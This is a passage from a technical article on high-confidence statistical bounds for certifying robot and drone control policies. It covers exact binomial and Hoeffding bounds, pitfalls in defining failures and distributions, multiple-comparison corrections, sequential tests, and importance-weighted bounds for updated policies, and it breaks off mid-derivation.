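# High-confidence bounds on policy performance as safety guarantees for robots and aerial vehicles

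## What a performance certificate claims and what must be specified first

A performance certificate for a robot is an upper bound on how often its control software will fail, or on the average penalty assigned to its behaviour, together with a confidence level and the conditions the bound covers. Engineers compute the bound by running many trials of the robot's task, in a simulator or on the real machine, and applying a statistical inequality to the results. A typical certificate is "with 95% confidence, the collision probability is at most 5%". This approach needs no formula for how the machine behaves, so it suits robots and aerial vehicles whose motion is too complicated to analyse on paper. Engineers must, however, specify carefully what counts as a trial and what counts as a failure, because a poor definition of either can make a correct certificate worthless.

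### A robot, a goal and some obstacles

The first example in Kobilarov's *Sample Complexity Bounds for Iterative Stochastic Policy Optimization* (2015) is a robot that must cross a floor to a goal without touching the round pillars in its way. The robot is a single point with a position and a velocity. At each time step it applies an acceleration, and a random disturbance adds to that acceleration.

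The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses into control commands. Kobilarov's rule adds up a pull towards the goal, a correction to the velocity, and a force that steers the robot around nearby obstacles. Three numbers, called gains, set the strength of these terms, and changing them gives a different policy. A *run* is one execution of the policy. Its *trajectory*, τ, is the record of all states and commands. Runs of the same policy give different trajectories because the starting point, the disturbances and possibly the goal vary.

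The *cost* J(τ) grades a trajectory with a single number. Kobilarov's typical choice adds up the control effort at every step and a penalty for ending far from the goal. The *constraint* is a condition that the trajectory must meet, in the form g(τ) ≤ 0. For a pillar of radius r centred at c, and a robot at position p, the condition is

r − ‖p − c‖ ≤ 0,

which holds when the robot is at least r away from the centre. It must hold for every pillar at every time step, so one can take g(τ) to be the largest of all these values. One bad step in a thousand makes the whole run a *constraint violation*.

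The *failure probability* is the chance that a future run contains a constraint violation. Kobilarov writes it as an expected value:

P(g(τ) > 0) = E[ I{g(τ) > 0} ].

The indicator I equals 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over all the runs that could occur. The equation holds because the average of a quantity that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise is q. It expresses a collision probability as the expected value of a cost that is always 0 or 1, so any inequality that bounds an expected cost also bounds a collision probability. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) still treats the two-valued case separately, because that case allows much tighter bounds than a general cost does.

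### Two probabilities in one statement

The failure probability q is a fixed number, and nobody knows it. What a team has is a batch of n runs with some count of collisions in it, from which it computes a bound q̄. Another batch of n runs would contain another count and lead to another bound. The bound is therefore random, and now and then a lucky batch will produce one that is too low. The *confidence level*, 1 − δ, is the probability that this does not happen:

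Pr[ q ≤ q̄ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability concerns the runs the team used as evidence, while q is the probability that a future run fails.

Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the distinction in simulation. They set δ to 0.2, ran Ant, a simulated walking robot, 100 times, and computed the bound on its failure probability. They then repeated the procedure 1,000 times with fresh runs. Some of the bounds were below the true failure probability, which the theory permits for about a fifth of them. Someone who holds a single certificate cannot tell whether its bound is one of these.

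"With 99% chance the robot will not collide" gives only the probability of a safe run. It asserts that the collision probability q is at most 1%, with no allowance for the finite number of trials. "With 99% confidence, the collision rate is at most 1%" makes that allowance by also giving a confidence level for the bound. The 99% and 1% add up to 100% only because someone chose them that way, and a certificate can just as well have 99% confidence and a collision bound of 30%.

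Kobilarov words the guarantee both ways on the same page. He first gives the example "with 99% chance the robot will not collide with obstacles", then applies the 99% to the claim that the collision probability is below some value Y. The second wording matches the theorem he proves. In his first quadrotor simulation, the confidence level is 95%, but the estimated collision probability after training is around 15%. A reader who took the 95% for the chance of a safe flight would underestimate the collision risk by a factor of about three.

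The two probabilities also have very different prices. Suppose that all n runs end without a collision. If the true failure probability were above ε, the chance of such a clean record would be less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the team needs enough runs to push this below δ:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

Bai, Tempo and Fu use this sample size for uncertain control systems in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, calling ε "accuracy" and 1 − δ "confidence". Certifying a collision rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence takes 459 runs without a collision. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% increases the total to only 1,375, but lowering the bound on the collision rate to one in a million, still at 99% confidence, takes about 4.6 million. Since high confidence requires relatively few extra runs, a certificate that advertises it may still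 guarantee very little about safety.

Vincent and colleagues prove that a safety test built on their bounds accepts an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. A confidence level of 95% does not mean that 95% of certified policies are safe, because that share also depends on how many of the submitted policies are unsafe. If a laboratory tests 1,000 policies at δ = 0.05 and 990 of them are unsafe, up to about 50 unsafe policies may pass, along with at most 10 safe ones. Five out of six certified policies could then be unsafe, even if every calculation is correct.

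### Choices to make before the first run

The statistics guarantee a bound on whatever quantity the team has defined, whether or not that quantity is worth bounding. The team also has to define the quantity before it sees any results. If it decides afterwards that a light brush against a pillar was not a collision, it has let the results influence what is being measured.

A certificate must first specify how long a run lasts. Vincent and colleagues fix a time horizon T in advance and count only what happens within it. If the robot needs fifteen seconds to reach the first pillar and a run lasts ten, every policy gets an excellent collision bound, including one that would hit the pillar at second sixteen. Any report of the bound must also state the run length, because one collision in a hundred runs means something different for ten-second runs than for hour-long ones, and nobody can convert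 the bound into a rate per flight hour without knowing the length.

A statistically sound estimate of failure probability can still miss unacceptable behaviour if failure is defined too narrowly. Ryan and Stengel, in *Stochastic Stability and Performance Robustness of Linear Multivariable Systems*, simulated a flexible robot arm whose tip had to move 4.8 centimetres. They counted a run as a failure if the tip left an envelope around the desired motion. From 500 runs with randomly varied arm properties, they estimated a failure probability of 0.184, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.151 to 0.221. But some of the motions that stayed inside the envelope changed too abruptly to be acceptable in practice, and they suggested adding an envelope around the rate of change.

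A robot that never leaves the starting point never hits a pillar, so if only collisions count as failures, its policy gets the best possible certificate. Failure to reach the goal has to count too, either in the constraint or through a bound on the cost. The time between collision checks also matters. In Kobilarov's first quadrotor simulation, the vehicle flies at an average of 20 metres per second, or two metres every tenth of a second. If the software checked for collisions only ten times a second, the vehicle could pass through a thin wall between checks and the run would count as safe.

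A certificate on expected cost, as opposed to failure probability, requires an upper limit b such that 0 ≤ J(τ) ≤ b for every possible run. Vincent and colleagues explain that this limit is necessary unless one makes some other assumption about extreme costs, because a rare event with an enormous cost can raise the average by any amount and may well not appear in a finite set of runs. For a failure probability, the limit is automatically 1. For other costs, the engineer can multiply the largest possible cost per time step by the number of steps, or cap the cost at a chosen value.

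If the cost limit b is set too high, the bound is still true but useless. Vincent and colleagues' formula for expected cost multiplies b by a weight that depends on the number of runs and the confidence level. For 200 runs and 95% confidence, the weight is about 0.087. If typical runs cost 5 and the engineer has set b at 1,000 to be safe, this term alone adds 87 to the bound. Capping the cost at 10 fixes this, but a crash that destroys the robot then counts no more than a clumsy detour.

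A performance certificate also requires a specified *operating distribution*, the probability distribution of starts, disturbances, goals and environments from which the runs come. Bai and colleagues write that the failure probability is "meaningless" without a reason for the chosen distribution, because the same system has a failure probability of 0 if all the probability is on conditions it handles well and 1 if all of it is on conditions it cannot handle.

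Real choices of distribution are less extreme, but they still have a large effect on the result. In *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, Stengel and Ryan studied a well-known example of a controller with thin safety margins, in which one uncertain number sets how strongly the control acts on the system. For a low-gain version, they estimated a 48% probability of instability when the uncertain number followed a bell curve and 27% when it was uniform over an interval. The uniform estimate would have been zero if the interval had ended just inside the true limits of stability. A high-gain version had a 33% probability of instability under a bell curve whose width was scaled to that version. With the same bell curve width as the low-gain version, its probability rose to 96%, which made it appear the less safe of the two.

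Bai and colleagues favour the uniform distribution and prove that it is optimal by two worst-case criteria. It is a reasonable default for the unknown mass of a component, but it describes wind poorly, because calm days and storms occur in proportions that one can measure. For robots it is usually better to measure the distribution and state it next to the bound. If the runs come from a simulator, the simulator is also part of the distribution. Vincent and colleagues have to assume that the simulator reproduces the real randomness exactly, which they concede never quite happens.

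An average over conditions can also hide a bad one. In one of his quadrotor simulations, Kobilarov draws the goal at random along the northern edge of a campus map and writes that the bound will therefore apply to any future goal in that environment. The bound applies to goals drawn in the same random way, but not to each goal individually. If one goal in fifty lies behind a building, half of all runs to it end in a collision, and the other goals are harmless, then the overall collision rate is 1%. An operator who always flies to the bad goal will have a collision rate of about 50%.

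Last, the team has to decide what counts as one independent observation. Vincent and colleagues assume that runs are independent and identically distributed, meaning that no run influences another and conditions do not drift between them. A simulator that draws everything afresh for each run meets this condition, but field tests often do not. If a drone makes 59 flights on each of ten days without a collision, treating the 590 flights as independent gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the collision probability at 95% confidence. But suppose collisions depend on the day's wind, so that almost every flight would collide on some days and none would on others. The team has then sampled the wind only ten times. Ten days without a collision support only the claim that at most 26% of days are bad, at the same confidence level, and the extra flights within each day add almost no information.

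The same reasoning applies when a team flies many routes through a few buildings, or flies one airframe many times and then certifies the fleet. The safe choice for n is the number of units the team drew independently at random, which is the number of days if it sampled days.

### From control theory to learning theory

Control engineers thought this way well before anyone applied the approach to learned robot behaviour. In the 1980s the usual guarantee for a controller was a margin, meaning a proof that the system stays stable as long as its properties deviate from the design by less than some amount. Stengel and Ryan objected in 1989 that such guarantees were often unduly conservative and only weakly related to how physical parameters actually vary. They proposed drawing the parameters at random, checking each draw for stability, and reporting the share of unstable draws as the *probability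 of instability*. The idea came from an analysis of the Space Shuttle's flight control system. Their paper left the confidence of small samples to future work. In 1990, Ryan and Stengel treated each draw as a pass-or-fail trial and gave a confidence interval for the probability of instability.

The same two researchers, Ryan by then publishing as Ray, also published the method in journals. *A monte carlo approach to the analysis of control system robustness* (Ray and Stengel, 1993) demonstrated it on a flexible robot arm, and *Application of stochastic robustness to aircraft control systems* (Ray and Stengel) demonstrated it on an aircraft with forward-swept wings.

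A second push came from the theory of computation, where researchers showed during the 1990s that many exact robustness questions are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm answers them in reasonable time once the system is large. One such question is whether a system stays stable for every combination of parameters within given intervals. Vidyasagar and Blondel (2001), in *Probabilistic solutions to some NP-hard matrix problems*, concluded that one had to relax what counts as solving a problem. Their test draws parameter combinations at random, answers "no" if any of them is unstable, and answers "yes" otherwise. A "no" is always correct, but a "yes" may be wrong, and the number of draws controls how wrong, through the same formula that gave 459 clean runs above. Tempo and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, had already worked out how many samples are needed for a chosen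 accuracy and confidence.

The number of draws in this formula does not depend on how many parameters the system has. In a systematic search, the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Stengel and Ryan calculated that searching ten parameters at ten levels each would take ten billion evaluations.

A worst-case proof gives a different kind of guarantee. An engineer with a mathematical model of the robot and a hard limit on the disturbance, say a sideways force that never exceeds 3 newtons, may be able to prove that the robot never collides under any disturbance within the limit. The result has no failure probability or confidence level, and it is the stronger guarantee when the model and limit are really known. But the engineer needs both before starting, and the proof no longer applies if a gust exceeds the limit. No such proof is possible when disturbances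 have no limit. Kobilarov gives his point robot Gaussian disturbances, which can in principle take any size, and a large enough push will drive any robot with limited acceleration into a pillar. Even with a limit, the engineer often has to choose between a calculation that takes too long and a guarantee that is far too cautious. Calafiore, Dabbene and Tempo, in *A Survey of Randomized Algorithms for Control Synthesis and Performance Verification*, consider avoiding this trade-off the main attraction of random sampling. Sampling needs neither the model nor the limit, but it cannot prove that the robot will never collide.

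Everything so far concerns a controller that someone has already chosen. Design is harder because the engineer compares many candidates on the same samples, and some will look good by luck. To deal with this, control theorists borrowed bounds from statistical learning theory that hold for a whole family of candidates at once. The number of samples needed depends on how flexible the family is, which is commonly measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the family can split into two groups in every possible way. Vidyasagar and Blondel used this dimension to extend their random tests from checking controllers to finding them. For estimating one failure probability to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, a standard inequality gives a sample size of 738. For a family of dimension 10, the formula in their paper gives around a million.

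Hara and Vidyasagar (2000), in *Randomized Algorithms for Robust Controller Synthesis Using Statistical Learning Theory*, argued that many robust control problems come down to minimising an expected value. Kobilarov also minimises an expected value, the expected cost of a run. But his policy changes after every batch of runs, so the evidence for a new policy comes from runs of older policies. This complication did not arise in the earlier work on fixed controllers.

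## Bounding a fixed policy from fresh runs

A policy is simplest to certify once it is finished. The team freezes the control software, draws n independent runs from the operating distribution, counts the k runs that contain a constraint violation, and uses n and k to compute an upper bound on the failure probability q. These must be *fresh runs*, meaning runs that were not used to choose the policy. The proof in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), which trains policies under a limit on their failure probability, relies on this condition. Once training has fixed the policy, each new run is an independent trial with the same unknown q. This isn't true of the training runs, because the policy was chosen partly for doing well on them.

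### From a count to a bound

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any score between 0 and 1. If p̂ is the average score over n independent runs, then with confidence 1 − δ the true average is at most

p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

To bound a failure probability, score each failed run 1 and every other run 0, so that the mean score is the observed failure rate, p̂ = k/n, for k failures in n runs. With 200 runs and 95% confidence, the inequality gives an upper bound 8.7 percentage points above the observed rate, whatever that rate is.

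The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, applies only to pass-or-fail results. For any supposed failure rate q′, one can calculate the probability of seeing k failures or fewer in n runs, written Bin(k; n, q′). If this probability is below δ, the record would be surprisingly good for a policy with that failure rate, and the method rules the rate out. The bound is the largest rate that remains:

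q̄ = max{ q′ : Bin(k; n, q′) ≥ δ }.

With no failures, Bin(0; n, q′) is (1 − q′)ⁿ, so the bound becomes 1 − δ^(1/n). For 200 runs at 95% confidence, this is 1.5%. For other failure counts, a computer finds the bound by numerical search.

The table gives 95% upper bounds from 200 runs. The last column uses the textbook approximation, which treats the observed failure rate as normally distributed.

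| Failures in 200 runs | Exact binomial | Hoeffding | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 8.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 13.7% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 56.0% | 58.7% | 55.8% |

Hoeffding's margin is wide enough for the most variable score possible, a fair coin flip. A policy that fails half the time is that variable, so the first two columns nearly agree in the last row. A policy that rarely fails produces less variable counts, which narrows the exact bound's margin but not Hoeffding's. The difference grows as the target failure rate falls. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure using the exact bound and 14,979 using Hoeffding's inequality.

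The only reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for a failure probability is therefore its convenience in proofs. It is useful for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) bounds two such scores for a learned controller. One measures how often the system applies the controller's proposals, and the other compares the controller's cost with that of a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/2, so both hold with confidence 1 − δ.

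The normal approximation is unreliable when failures are rare, which is when safety engineers would want to use it. After 200 runs without a failure, it gives an upper bound of zero, as if the policy could never fail. After one failure in 200 runs, it gives 1.3%, which is still lower than the exact bound for no failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies whose inner workings are unknown, avoids the approximation for this reason and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound.

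*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) describes even the exact bound as loose and says that it may require more runs than necessary. The bound is loose because failures occur in whole numbers. If the true failure rate is 5%, a team with 200 runs gets a bound below 5% only when it sees four failures or fewer, which happens 2.6% of the time. The bound is then right 97.4% of the time, although the team asked for only 95%. Vincent and colleagues point out that no method can improve on the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound unless it adds randomness. With such a method, two teams with identical records could publish different bounds, which would be awkward to explain to a regulator. It seems reasonable to accept a slightly loose bound to avoid this.

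### What a record without failures is worth

In a typical good result, *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) reports that none of 200 trajectories in each of five test settings exceeded the permitted risk at any decision time. The 95% upper bound on the probability of exceeding it was therefore 1.5% in each setting.

A failure rate of 1.5% matters for a machine that will run many times, because at that rate another 100 runs would have a 78% chance of containing at least one failure. The 200 successes cannot rule out a rate of 1.5%, because a policy with that failure rate would succeed 200 times in a row about one time in twenty.

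For small failure rates, the 95% upper bound after n runs without a failure is close to 3/n, so each tenfold improvement takes about ten times as many runs. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes 299 failure-free runs, and certifying 0.1% takes 2,995. At five minutes per run, including the time to reset the vehicle, that is about 25 hours of testing for 1% and 250 hours for 0.1%.

To pass the 299-run test reliably, a policy also needs a failure rate well below 1%. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the target but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A team can improve these odds by planning a longer test that allows some failures. The exact bound also certifies a failure rate of at most 1% after one failure in 473 runs or two in 628. With the 628-run plan, the policy with a 0.1% failure rate passes 97% of the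 time. The team has to choose its plan before the first run, for reasons discussed below.

### Average cost and the bad tail

A failure probability does not measure how severe the failures are, or how good or bad the runs without a failure are. For a cost that can take many values, Vincent and colleagues bound three other quantities: the expected cost, the value-at-risk and the conditional value-at-risk. The last two come from finance, where investors use them to describe bad outcomes.

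The bound on expected cost is the average of the n observed costs after a share ε of the total weight is moved from the lowest costs to the cost limit b. With 200 runs at 95% confidence, this moves all the weight of the 17 lowest costs and about a third of the 18th's. Hoeffding's inequality uses the same ε but adds εb to the average without removing anything, so its bound is never lower when costs cannot be negative.

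*Value-at-risk* at level τ is the cost that a fraction τ of runs do not exceed. At τ = 0.95, only one run in twenty exceeds it. The upper bound on value-at-risk is one of the observed costs, and the binomial distribution determines which one. With 200 runs and 95% confidence, it is the fifth largest. This bound needs no cost limit, because value-at-risk does not depend on how bad the worst 5% of runs are. The weakness is that a policy that scrapes a wall in 4% of its runs can have the same value-at-risk at the 95% level as one that destroys the vehicle in 4%.

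*Conditional value-at-risk* is the average cost of the worst runs beyond that point. At τ = 0.9, it is the average over the worst tenth of runs. It reflects the cost of the destroyed vehicle, but it is much harder to bound. With 200 runs at 95% confidence, 87% of the weight in the bound for the worst tenth falls on the cost limit b, and the rest falls on observed costs. For the worst twentieth, the bound equals b until the team has at least 600 runs. A guarantee about rare, expensive crashes therefore depends mostly on the assumed cost limit unless the team has a great many runs.

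The test of the failure bound on Ant, described earlier, was one of four that Vincent and colleagues ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The other three covered expected cost on Ant, and value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk (both with τ = 0.7) on two more simulated robots, Half Cheetah and Swimmer. The researchers estimated each true value from 10,000 runs, and every bound held at least as often as guaranteed. The bounds on value-at-risk and failure probability were tight, while those on expected cost and conditional value-at-risk were somewhat loose. The tasks were simple in that only the starting state was random and each run lasted 20 time steps.

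The safety test built on these bounds accepts a policy if its bound is at most a chosen limit C. The probability of a false acceptance is guaranteed to be at most δ. Vincent and colleagues checked this guarantee with 20 randomly generated policies for Ant, requiring the robot's torso to stay within a set height range for a whole run with probability at least 0.7. They repeated the test 1,000 times for each policy, using ten runs each time and δ = 0.2. Policies that broke the requirement passed less than 20% of the time.

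The guarantee limits the chance of accepting a policy that doesn't meet the requirement, but not the chance of rejecting one that does. That limit is the same for any number of runs, but a test with few runs rejects many good policies. With ten runs, this test accepts a policy that fails at most once. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time meets the requirement, yet it passes only 38% of the time. With 100 runs, the test allows up to 25 failures, and the same policy passes 91% of the time.

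A team may want to test whether a policy is safe and then, if it passes, bound its cost. Vincent and colleagues use separate runs for the two steps. If the team reused the first runs, it would compute the cost bound only from batches with results good enough to pass the safety test.

### Certifying the best of several policies

Suppose a team tests ten candidate policies in 200 runs each and picks one that had no failures. The exact bound for that policy alone is 1.5%, but it does not account for the team choosing from ten policies. If all ten have a true failure rate of 1.5%, there is a 39% chance that at least one has no failures in its 200 runs.

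Vincent and colleagues prove that the lowest of K separate bounds, each with confidence 1 − δ, holds with probability at least (1 − δ)^K. For ten bounds at 95%, this is only 60%. The worst case occurs when all the policies are equally good, since the lowest bound is then right only if every bound is right. When one policy is so much better that its costs never overlap with those of the others, luck cannot affect the choice and the confidence remains 95%. The team does not know which situation it is in, so it has to prepare for the worst one. It does this by computing every bound with a smaller error probability:

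δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K).

For K = 10 and δ = 0.05, δ′ is about 0.005, and the bound for 200 failure-free runs rises from 1.5% to 2.6%. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates and is only 4.8% for K = 1,000. The formula assumes separate runs for each policy. If all candidates face the same randomly drawn environments, their results are not independent, and the team should use δ′ = δ/K, which is slightly stricter.

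Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom. They generated 20 plans for turning an egg over and ran each plan 30 times, randomly varying the egg's density and friction. They then chose the plan with the lowest bound on value-at-risk, at τ = 0.7 and 80% confidence. At these settings, the uncorrected bound is the 24th smallest of a plan's 30 costs, and the corrected bound is the 27th smallest. Over 500 repetitions of the whole procedure, the corrected bound held at least 80% of the time, while the uncorrected bound held less often than that.

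It is often better to choose a policy with one set of runs and certify it with another. Suppose a team tests ten policies for 200 runs each, or 2,000 in total. If the winner never fails, the bound on its failure rate is 2.6% after correcting for the choice among ten. The team could instead spend 100 runs on each policy, pick the most promising, and give it the remaining 1,000 runs. A bound computed from only those fresh runs needs no correction, and it is 0.3% if all 1,000 succeed. The team is less likely to pick the best policy this way, but that matters little if several candidates are good. The correction makes more sense when the runs already exist and new ones are expensive.

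Neither approach works for training that adjusts continuous gains, because there is no finite list of candidates to count. Training that reuses its own runs needs a different kind of bound.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The bounds so far assume that the team chose n before it saw any results. People who run robots find this hard to stick to because results arrive one at a time, each run takes effort, and they are tempted to stop after a good streak or continue after a bad one.

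Suppose the team that planned 299 runs to certify a failure rate of 1% sees one failure. A plan of 473 runs would have allowed one failure, so the team adds 174 runs, and they all succeed. Either plan alone would accept a policy with a failure rate just above 1% at most 5% of the time, but with both chances the policy passes 7.6% of the time. If the team is also willing to accept two failures in 628 runs, the figure is 9.3%, and it rises with every further extension. The final report would show only the total count and a calculation that looks valid.

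One repair is to divide the error probability among the occasions on which the team may stop. A team that plans to look at its results five times can allow each look an error probability of 1%. If it stops at 200 runs with no failures, its bound is then 2.3% instead of 1.5%. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) divides δ among all possible sample sizes, in shares that add up to δ. Its bounds hold for every n at once, so the team can stop whenever it likes. How much looser the bounds become depends on how δ is divided. If the share for n runs is δ/(n(n + 1)), the bound after 200 runs with no failures is 6.6%.

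Sequential tests usually do better by accumulating evidence in a single number. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use this approach to decide whether a new robot policy is better than an old one. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with X₀ = 1 and updates after each pair of runs:

Xₙ₊₁ = (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)) Xₙ.

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how strongly one result counts. ξ can change between runs but must be set before the next result is known. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the average multiplier is at most 1, so X does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that X *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the team can check X after every run and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of falsely claiming that the new policy is better.

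The same idea can certify a single policy's failure rate. The running total starts at 1 again, grows by a factor of about 1.005 after each success, and halves after each failure. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the average multiplier is at most 1, so reaching 20 certifies a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. This takes 595 runs if none fails, and each failure adds about 138. A fixed test needs only 299 runs, but all of them must succeed. The sequential test can continue after a failure for as long as the team can do more runs.

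So far, robotics researchers have used sequential tests mainly to compare policies. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test designed for pass-or-fail results and small numbers of trials. The evaluator chooses an error limit and a maximum number of trials per policy. STEP spreads the permitted error evenly over the trials and calculates in advance which success counts justify stopping at each point. In simulations with a 5% error limit, STEP stayed within the limit, while a standard fixed-sample test applied after every trial exceeded it.

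The researchers then tested STEP on physical robots. In one task, a two-armed robot folded a towel under two versions of a policy, one trained for much longer than the other. Over 50 trials each, the versions succeeded 56% and 92% of the time. STEP would have identified the better one after 19 trials per version. When the researchers raised the maximum from 50 trials to 500, the decision came after 23, so setting a generous maximum adds few trials. The trials covered five starting arrangements of the towel, repeated ten times each, so the result applies to those five and is only weak evidence about others.

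The savings were larger in simulation, where two policies attempted three tasks of different difficulty. A fixed plan used 500 trials per policy on each task, or 1,500 per policy in total. STEP needed 36, 131 and 225 trials on the three tasks, or 392 per policy, while the better of two existing sequential methods needed 554. But when policies perform similarly, no stopping rule can help much. On a task of placing a carrot on a plate, two policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 physical trials, and none of the sequential methods detected a difference. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming a gap of that size would require allowing up to about 500 trials, roughly ten times what robotics papers normally use.

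N-SCORE reduces the number of runs further by giving partial credit, for example for finishing four subtasks out of six. On five simulated tasks with a fixed budget of 2,000 runs, it used 598, compared with 1,280 for STEP on pass-or-fail results. On physical robots, it used 286 of 500 runs, compared with 376 for STEP. But the two tests measure different things, since a policy can make more progress on average and still finish the task less often. A high progress score is also not evidence of few collisions.

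Comparing many policies again creates multiple chances of error. Ten policies form 45 pairs, and dividing a 5% error limit equally leaves about 0.1% for each pair. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reallocates the shares of decided pairs to the undecided ones. On physical-robot benchmarks, this required up to 50% fewer runs than earlier methods with the same kind of guarantee. The evaluator can use a ranking predicted in simulation to set the initial shares, provided they are fixed before the first run. A bad prediction means more runs are needed, but the error limit still holds.

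None of these comparisons replaces a certificate. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* argues that knowing which policy is better is not enough, and this is clearly true for safety, since the better of two policies may still crash in a third of its runs. In a sequential test, the results can also affect only the number of runs, not the policy being tested. If an engineer changes a gain after a crash, the earlier runs are evidence about the old policy, and the count for the new one restarts at zero unless the old runs can be reweighted.

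## Bounding a changed policy from the runs of earlier policies

Engineers usually improve a robot's policy in rounds. They run the current policy a few hundred times, adjust its gains based on the results, and use the new gains in the next round. Before that round, they want an upper bound on how often the new policy will fail, but they have no runs of it yet.

Kobilarov can use the old runs only if they include gains that the new policy might use. If each policy had one fixed set of gains, the old runs would not include a changed policy's gains. His robot therefore draws its gains at random before each run from a *policy distribution*, usually a Gaussian, and training changes the distribution's mean and covariance. The resulting bound applies only to a robot that draws new gains before every run. One that always uses the mean gains could be safer or more dangerous than the average draw.

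### Reweighting the old runs

Let ξ be the gains, π₀(ξ) the old policy distribution and π(ξ) the new one. The expected cost under the new distribution is

J̄ = ∫∫ J(τ) p(τ|ξ) π(ξ) dτ dξ,

where p(τ|ξ) is the probability density of the trajectory τ when the robot uses the gains ξ. Nobody knows p(τ|ξ), because it depends on the robot's mechanics, the wind and everything else that happens during a run. But multiplying and dividing by π₀(ξ) turns the integral into an average over old runs, written E₀:

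J̄ = E₀[ J(τ) w(ξ) ],  with w(ξ) = π(ξ) / π₀(ξ).

The ratio w, called the *importance weight*, is large for gains that have become more likely and small for those that have become less likely. The unknown p(τ|ξ) is the same before and after the update, so it cancels, and the team needs only the two Gaussian densities it chose. If the wind picks up between rounds, p(τ|ξ) changes and the weights do not correct for the change.

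Suppose there is one gain, measured in units where the old distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training moves the mean to 1. A run with gain x then has weight e^(x − 1/2). The weight is 0.61 at the old mean, 1.65 at the new mean, and 12.2 at three standard deviations above the old mean. If 4 of 200 old runs failed, with weights 0.2, 0.6, 1.6 and 7.4, the estimated failure rate of the new policy is 9.8/200, or 4.9%, compared with an observed rate of 2%. The run with weight 7.4 contributes about three quarters of that estimate.

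### Why Hoeffding's inequality fails

Hoeffding's inequality needs a largest possible score, B, and its margin is proportional to B. The weight e^(x − 1/2) has no largest value, so B and the margin are both infinite. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, point out that the weight is unbounded for any two Gaussians with the same spread and different means. When the new distribution is narrower than the old one, the weight has a maximum, but it can be very large. With one gain, a new standard deviation 0.9 times the old one, and means two old standard deviations apart, the maximum is about 41,000. Hoeffding's margin for 200 runs at 95% confidence would then be about 3,600, although the failure probability being bounded cannot exceed 1.

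The plain weighted average can also be too low or too high. Occasionally a failed run has a huge weight and makes the estimate far too high. *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025) proves an error margin for this average that grows in proportion to 1/√δ, and shows that this kind of growth is unavoidable. Going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence multiplies such a margin by about 220, but only about doubles a margin proportional to √ln(1/δ), like Hoeffding's.

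An estimate that is too low is worse for safety. Suppose the new mean is six standard deviations from the old one and all 200 old runs ended in a collision. Almost every weight is then close to zero, so the estimated collision rate of the new policy would typically be around 0.1%. The estimate is low only because hardly any old run used gains like the new ones. A valid bound therefore needs a penalty that grows with the distance between the two distributions.

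### Catoni's function and the proof

The weights in the one-gain example have no maximum, but their average square is finite, about 2.7. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, showed that a finite variance is enough for a good estimate of an average, even when the data contain extreme values. With 100 samples and 98% confidence, his guarantee is more than twice as tight as the best worst-case guarantee for the ordinary average. According to *A Variance only Deviation Bound*, the basic idea of such a bound is to use a biased estimate of the mean that outliers hardly influence.

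Computing an interval from Catoni's estimate requires further information, most simply a known upper bound on the variance. Such a bound is usually unavailable, but a team that reweights old runs has one because the two policy distributions exactly determine the mean square of the weights.

Kobilarov uses a simplified version of Catoni's estimate. Suppose that there are L earlier policy distributions π₀, …, π_(L−1) and M runs from each, so N = LM runs in total. Let X₁, …, X_N be the weighted costs, each computed with the weight for the distribution that produced the run. Every X has the same average, J̄. Instead of averaging the X's directly, Kobilarov computes

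Ĵ_α = (1/(αN)) Σ ψ(αX_k),  with ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2).

ψ(x) is almost equal to x when x is small and grows only logarithmically when x is large. The positive number α sets where the change happens. With α = 0.055, a reasonable value for 2,000 runs, a weighted cost of 1 counts as 1.00, a cost of 100 as 56, and a cost of 10,000 as 218.

The proof has to show that the true cost J̄ rarely exceeds this estimate by much. It starts from Markov's inequality: the probability that a non-negative random quantity reaches a value v is at most its average divided by v. Applied to the exponential of the error, this gives, for any s,

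Pr[ αN(J̄ − Ĵ_α) ≥ s ] ≤ e^(−s) E[ exp(αN(J̄ − Ĵ_α)) ].

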